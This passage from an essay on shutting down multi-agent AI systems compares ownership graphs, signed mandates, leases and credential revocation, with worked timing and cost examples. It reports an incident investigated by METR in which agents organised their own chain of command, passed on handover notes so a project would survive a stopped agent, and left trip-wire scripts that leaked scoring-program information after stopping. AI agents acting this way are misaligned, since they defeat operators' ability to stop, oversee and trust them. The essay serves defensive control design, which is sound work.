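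The board soon had organisers. An agent called PHASEONE10841 posted the first message, and about ten hours later it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger remaining budget. METR calls the newcomer PHASEONE[big], with part of the name redacted. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often delegated parts of this work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents.

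OpenAI's experiments, not PHASEONE[big], had launched the 1,200 agents on the board, so an ownership graph built from those launches would show the organisers and their recruits at the same level. A cascading stop of PHASEONE[big] would therefore have stopped only that agent, while stopping the experiments would have stopped everyone on the board and the far larger number of agents that never used it. To select only the 1,200, an operator would have needed a record of which agents were messaging each other. METR's investigators built one afterwards by matching the messages to the agents' transcripts.

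Stopping PHASEONE10841 would not have ended the project once its handover notes were on the board, because an unrelated agent could continue from them.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the most important organisers. METR does not know why. It suspects an external process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing many budgets running out together, but it did not check the ends of their transcripts. Other agents were still running on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

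METR's figures are estimates. Its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, and those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The investigation did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so we cannot tell from this case whether an ownership graph would have shortened the attack. But the case is strong evidence that agents can form a chain of command unrelated to who launched them.

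It would be a mistake to treat an assignment as an ownership link, making an agent that accepts work a dependent of the agent that assigned it. An agent could then gain power over a stranger's subagent by sending it a message, and under the Kubernetes rule for multiple owners, the extra owner would keep that subagent alive after its real orchestrator had gone. A separate log of messages and assignments is safer. An operator can use it to choose which agents to stop without changing the ownership links the platform wrote.

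### Ending the record, the work and the authority

As in Kubernetes, a record can disappear while its process is still running. A finalizer can prevent this, but only if its controller checks everything the agent started. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents left "trip-wire" scripts that sent information about the scoring program to the message board after the agents had stopped. Checking only the agent's own process would have missed these scripts.

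Authority is a separate problem, because B's password for the customer database still works after B has stopped.

Removing a permission from a central list may not be enough either. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical procurement agent with a spending limit of $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its principal notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues conclude that a mid-task revocation must interrupt the agent.

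Sato (2026), in *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems*, proposes a way to make authority follow the launch tree. Each agent acts under a *mandate*, a signed token that lists the actions it may take on one particular object. A registry records which earlier mandate authorised each new one. For the database job, the mandates of A, B and C would descend from O's, and those of D and E from A's. Revocation would work as follows:

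1. The operator revokes O's mandate and asks for the revocation to cascade.
2. The system's enforcement component finds every mandate that descends from O's.
3. It adds all six mandates to a list of revoked mandates in one atomic step, so there is never a moment when O's mandate is invalid and D's is still good.
4. It records the whole cascade as a single event.

This is tidier than a Kubernetes deletion, which works through the tree one object at a time. Like L3M, it also prevents an agent from passing on permissions it does not have. Sato is inconsistent about how strict this limit is. The formal rule requires a subagent's permitted actions to be a subset of its parent's, but the introduction requires a *strict* subset, so every generation must lose at least one action. Under the stricter version, an orchestrator with three permitted actions could have only two generations of subagents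 that could do anything.

Sato's design is made for cascading revocation, but revoking an agent's authority does not by itself deal with its unfinished work. The system first revokes the agent's mandate unconditionally, then ends its session and classifies any unfinished work. The stop counts as clean if the agent was at a *natural breakpoint*, where no irreversible action is under way. If the agent had taken irreversible actions without completing its task, the case goes to a human.

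The scheme binds only services that check mandates, so a database that accepts an ordinary password would go on accepting it. The document is also an Internet-Draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards, treats as work in progress with no standing as a standard. This draft expires on 4 March 2027. Sato hopes it will become a standard, and its header gives "Standards Track" as the intended status.

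Deleting an agent's record does not by itself end the agent's work or authority. A platform can come close to ensuring that deletion ends both for its own agents if it stops each process from outside, issues every credential itself, and has services check those credentials at each use.

### When stopping does harm

Whether stopping is safer depends on what the agent is doing and why its orchestrator has gone. Suppose the chance of a $1 million incident is 1 in 1,000 for each hour that B runs unsupervised, an expected cost of $1,000 an hour. If B needs ten more minutes, letting it finish costs about $170 in expected harm, which is less than restarting the copy if a restart would cost $500. Now suppose somebody stopped O because an attacker was feeding it instructions, some of which may have reached B. The chance might then be 1 in 20 an hour, and the expected harm over the same ten minutes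 would be more than $8,000.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, but the comparison explains why a single rule for every ending works badly. It also shows why resumable work is valuable. If B saves its progress every few minutes, stopping it loses little work, so an operator can stop it first and investigate later.

Stopping a task partway does the most harm when the finished and unfinished parts depend on each other. While B is only copying rows, the old database stays complete, so an abrupt stop wastes only time. Once the team starts moving customers to the new database, a stop could leave orders split between the two. The natural breakpoints in Sato's draft help here because the task's designer can mark in advance where it is safe to stop.

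Subagents that monitor other agents need different treatment. Imagine that O has also launched W, which reads each of B's queries and blocks any that would export customer records. If a cascade stopped W ten seconds before B, B would be unsupervised at the moment when an operator had most reason to distrust it. Kubernetes does not let a user specify the order in which two dependents of the same owner stop. A platform could protect against this in two ways:

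- The database could refuse B's queries whenever W is not running. This is the safer arrangement, but a fault in W would halt B's work.
- The team could keep W outside O's tree and stop it only after confirming that B's process has ended. W would then need a time limit of its own, or it could become an orphaned agent.

For most other subagents, a fixed period for clean-up resolves the objection about unfinished work. An agent platform could ask the subagent to stop, wait perhaps two minutes, and then end the process by force. This is a compromise between Temporal's Terminate setting, which allows no clean-up, and its Request Cancel setting, which puts no limit on how long the child takes.

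Those two minutes are a risk if the agent is misbehaving. The platform can reduce the risk by withdrawing B's ordinary credentials at the start and issuing one that only lets B roll back the open transaction and record how much of the copy is complete. If the operator suspects B itself, a script prepared in advance should do the clean-up instead of B.

With this arrangement, stopping is usually safer than continuing when somebody has stopped the orchestrator on purpose, though not always after a normal finish.

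### What the promise can cover

"Reclaims everything it launched" could mean that after O stops, no trace of its work is still active anywhere. The four premises do not support that, because some work crosses into other organisations, some escapes the record and some cannot be undone. They do support a promise along these lines:

> When an authorised person stops an orchestrator, the platform stops every subagent recorded below that orchestrator, except those that someone with authority over the job has chosen to keep. It revokes the credentials it issued to the subagents being stopped, gives them a fixed time to clean up, and then kills any processes still running. It lists every subagent that it could not confirm had stopped.

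The list at the end is a large part of the benefit. If the machine running E is not responding, the operator can see this in the list and deal with the machine.

The promise also begins with a person giving an order, so it does not cover a crash.

### How a 60-second lease works

A *lease* is permission to run that expires unless someone renews it, so it also expires if the orchestrator crashes and stops renewing it. A healthy orchestrator can keep extending a lease, unlike the fixed deadline on an Agent Sandbox claim. A small program on each machine, outside the agent's control, has to end the agent when the lease runs out. Because this program doesn't need to receive a stop command, the lease still works if the machine loses its network connection.

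Suppose every subagent has a 60-second lease, each agent renews the leases of its own children every 20 seconds, and O vanishes at 12:00:45:

1. O last renewed the leases of A, B and C at 12:00:40. They expire at 12:01:40, and all three agents stop, 55 seconds after O vanished.
2. Until then A was healthy and kept renewing the leases of D and E, most recently at 12:01:30.
3. Those leases expire at 12:02:30, and D and E stop, 105 seconds after O vanished.

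In general, for a lease of $L$ seconds renewed every $r$ seconds, an agent $d$ levels below O stops after a time $t$ that satisfies

$$
d(L - r) \leq t \leq dL
$$

With these settings, A, B and C stop after 40 to 60 seconds, and D and E after 80 to 120 seconds. An agent at the fifth level, the deepest that OpenClaw allows, could run for five minutes.

The team could avoid the delay at lower levels by having O renew a single lease for the whole job. All five subagents would then stop within 60 seconds of O vanishing, but the loss of A would no longer stop D and E:

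| Event | Each parent renews its own children | O renews one lease for the job |
|---|---|---|
| O vanishes | A, B and C stop after 40–60 seconds, D and E after 80–120 | All five stop after 40–60 seconds |
| A vanishes | D and E stop after 40–60 seconds | D and E continue |

An ownership graph removes this choice. Every agent could report to a central lease service every 20 seconds, and the service could let D run only while both A and O had reported within the last 60 seconds. D would then stop within 60 seconds of losing either. To do this, the service needs a record that O launched A and A launched D.

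Unlike a graph, leases can stop subagents when nothing is wrong, because a slow orchestrator looks the same as a dead one. Say O renews its leases at 12:10:00, and at 12:10:05 it sends a long request to its language model and waits 90 seconds for the reply. The leases run out at 12:11:00. When O resumes at 12:11:35, A, B and C have stopped, and D and E will soon stop too. With these settings, a pause of up to 40 seconds is always harmless, and one of more than 60 seconds always stops the subagents. For pauses in between, the outcome depends on when the pause begins.

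There are several ways to reduce this cost, and each gives something up:

- **A longer lease.** A ten-minute lease would survive almost any model call, but B could then run for ten minutes after O vanished, and D and E for twenty.
- **Renewal by a separate program.** A helper running beside O could renew the leases while O waits. But if O got stuck in a loop and stopped supervising anyone, the helper would keep renewing them.
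- **A pause before the end.** When a lease lapses, the platform could block the subagent's tool calls but keep its process and memory, and end it only if O had not returned after ten more minutes. A slow reply would then cost a short interruption. The platform has to pay to keep idle agents in memory, and an operation that B had already started might not tolerate the wait.

Pausing agents first seems the best of these options, because model calls vary widely in length and restarting an agent can waste hours of work.

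### Revoking credentials

Revoking a process's credential removes its access but doesn't stop the process. At the end of the Hugging Face incident, for example, some of the remaining agents were still running when the company locked them out on 13 July. According to METR, one agent reported on the message board that its token was invalid, and another took the error for a temporary fault and decided to wait.

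Hugging Face could do this although it had launched none of the agents and had no authority over OpenAI's machines. A service can always refuse a credential, so revocation works across the organisational boundaries where an ownership graph ends. Revocation also stops work that nobody recorded. For example, if B left an unrecorded background program copying rows with B's own credential, the program would fail at its next query.

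This cuts off B alone only if each agent has its own credential. If all six agents used one service account, the other five would lose access too. Reid and colleagues advise against shared credentials because nobody can then trace an action to the person responsible. Credentials that expire after five minutes would add the main benefit of a lease, because an orphaned agent that could not obtain a new one would lose access even if nobody noticed it was orphaned.

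Revoking credentials does not stop work that needs no credential. D could keep rewriting files on its own machine, and any data B had already copied would stay where B put it.

### Whether the methods compete

Each method needs something different in order to work:

| | Ownership graph | Lease | Credential revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | An order to stop | Missing renewals | An order, or expiry |
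| What it ends | Recorded agents | Any agent with a lease | Access to services that check the credential |
| Speed | As fast as commands can travel | Up to the length of the lease, or longer at lower levels | The next time the service checks |
| Can it stop one branch? | Yes | Only if someone has recorded the branch | Only if each agent has its own credential |
| What it misses | Unrecorded work, machines it cannot reach | Programs outside the lease program's control | Work that needs no credential |
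| Main mistake | Stopping useful work through a wrong link | Stopping healthy agents when an orchestrator is slow | Cutting off other agents that share a key |

In simple systems, short leases and short-lived credentials can make the ownership graph unnecessary. If every agent expires within a minute or two unless renewed, orphaned agents disappear by themselves, and nobody has to maintain links that might be wrong. A coding tool that starts a few helpers for several minutes, and does not let them start any of their own, needs little more than a lease and a label for the job.

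The argument fails once agents launch other agents and run for hours. To stop the code conversion and keep the database copy, an operator has to know which leases to withhold. If each parent renews its own children's leases, only A has that information about D and E, and A may be the agent that has crashed or is misbehaving. Two minutes is also a long time for an agent that is deleting files. And an expired lease doesn't give the operator a list of agents for checking that everything has stopped.

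The methods therefore work best together, with the graph identifying which agents to stop. If an operator stopped A, the launch service would look up D and E in the graph, refuse new launches below A, withdraw the ordinary credentials of all three and tell their machines to stop them. If the service could not reach one of the machines, its lease would still expire. Any unrecorded program that A had left running would lose whatever access depended on A's credentials.

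A platform needs an ownership graph when subagents can launch subagents, or when someone may need to stop one part of a job and keep the rest. It does not need one if agents cannot launch other agents. A team that cannot build everything at once should probably start by giving every agent separate, short-lived credentials and a time limit, because both still give some protection when the ownership records are wrong.
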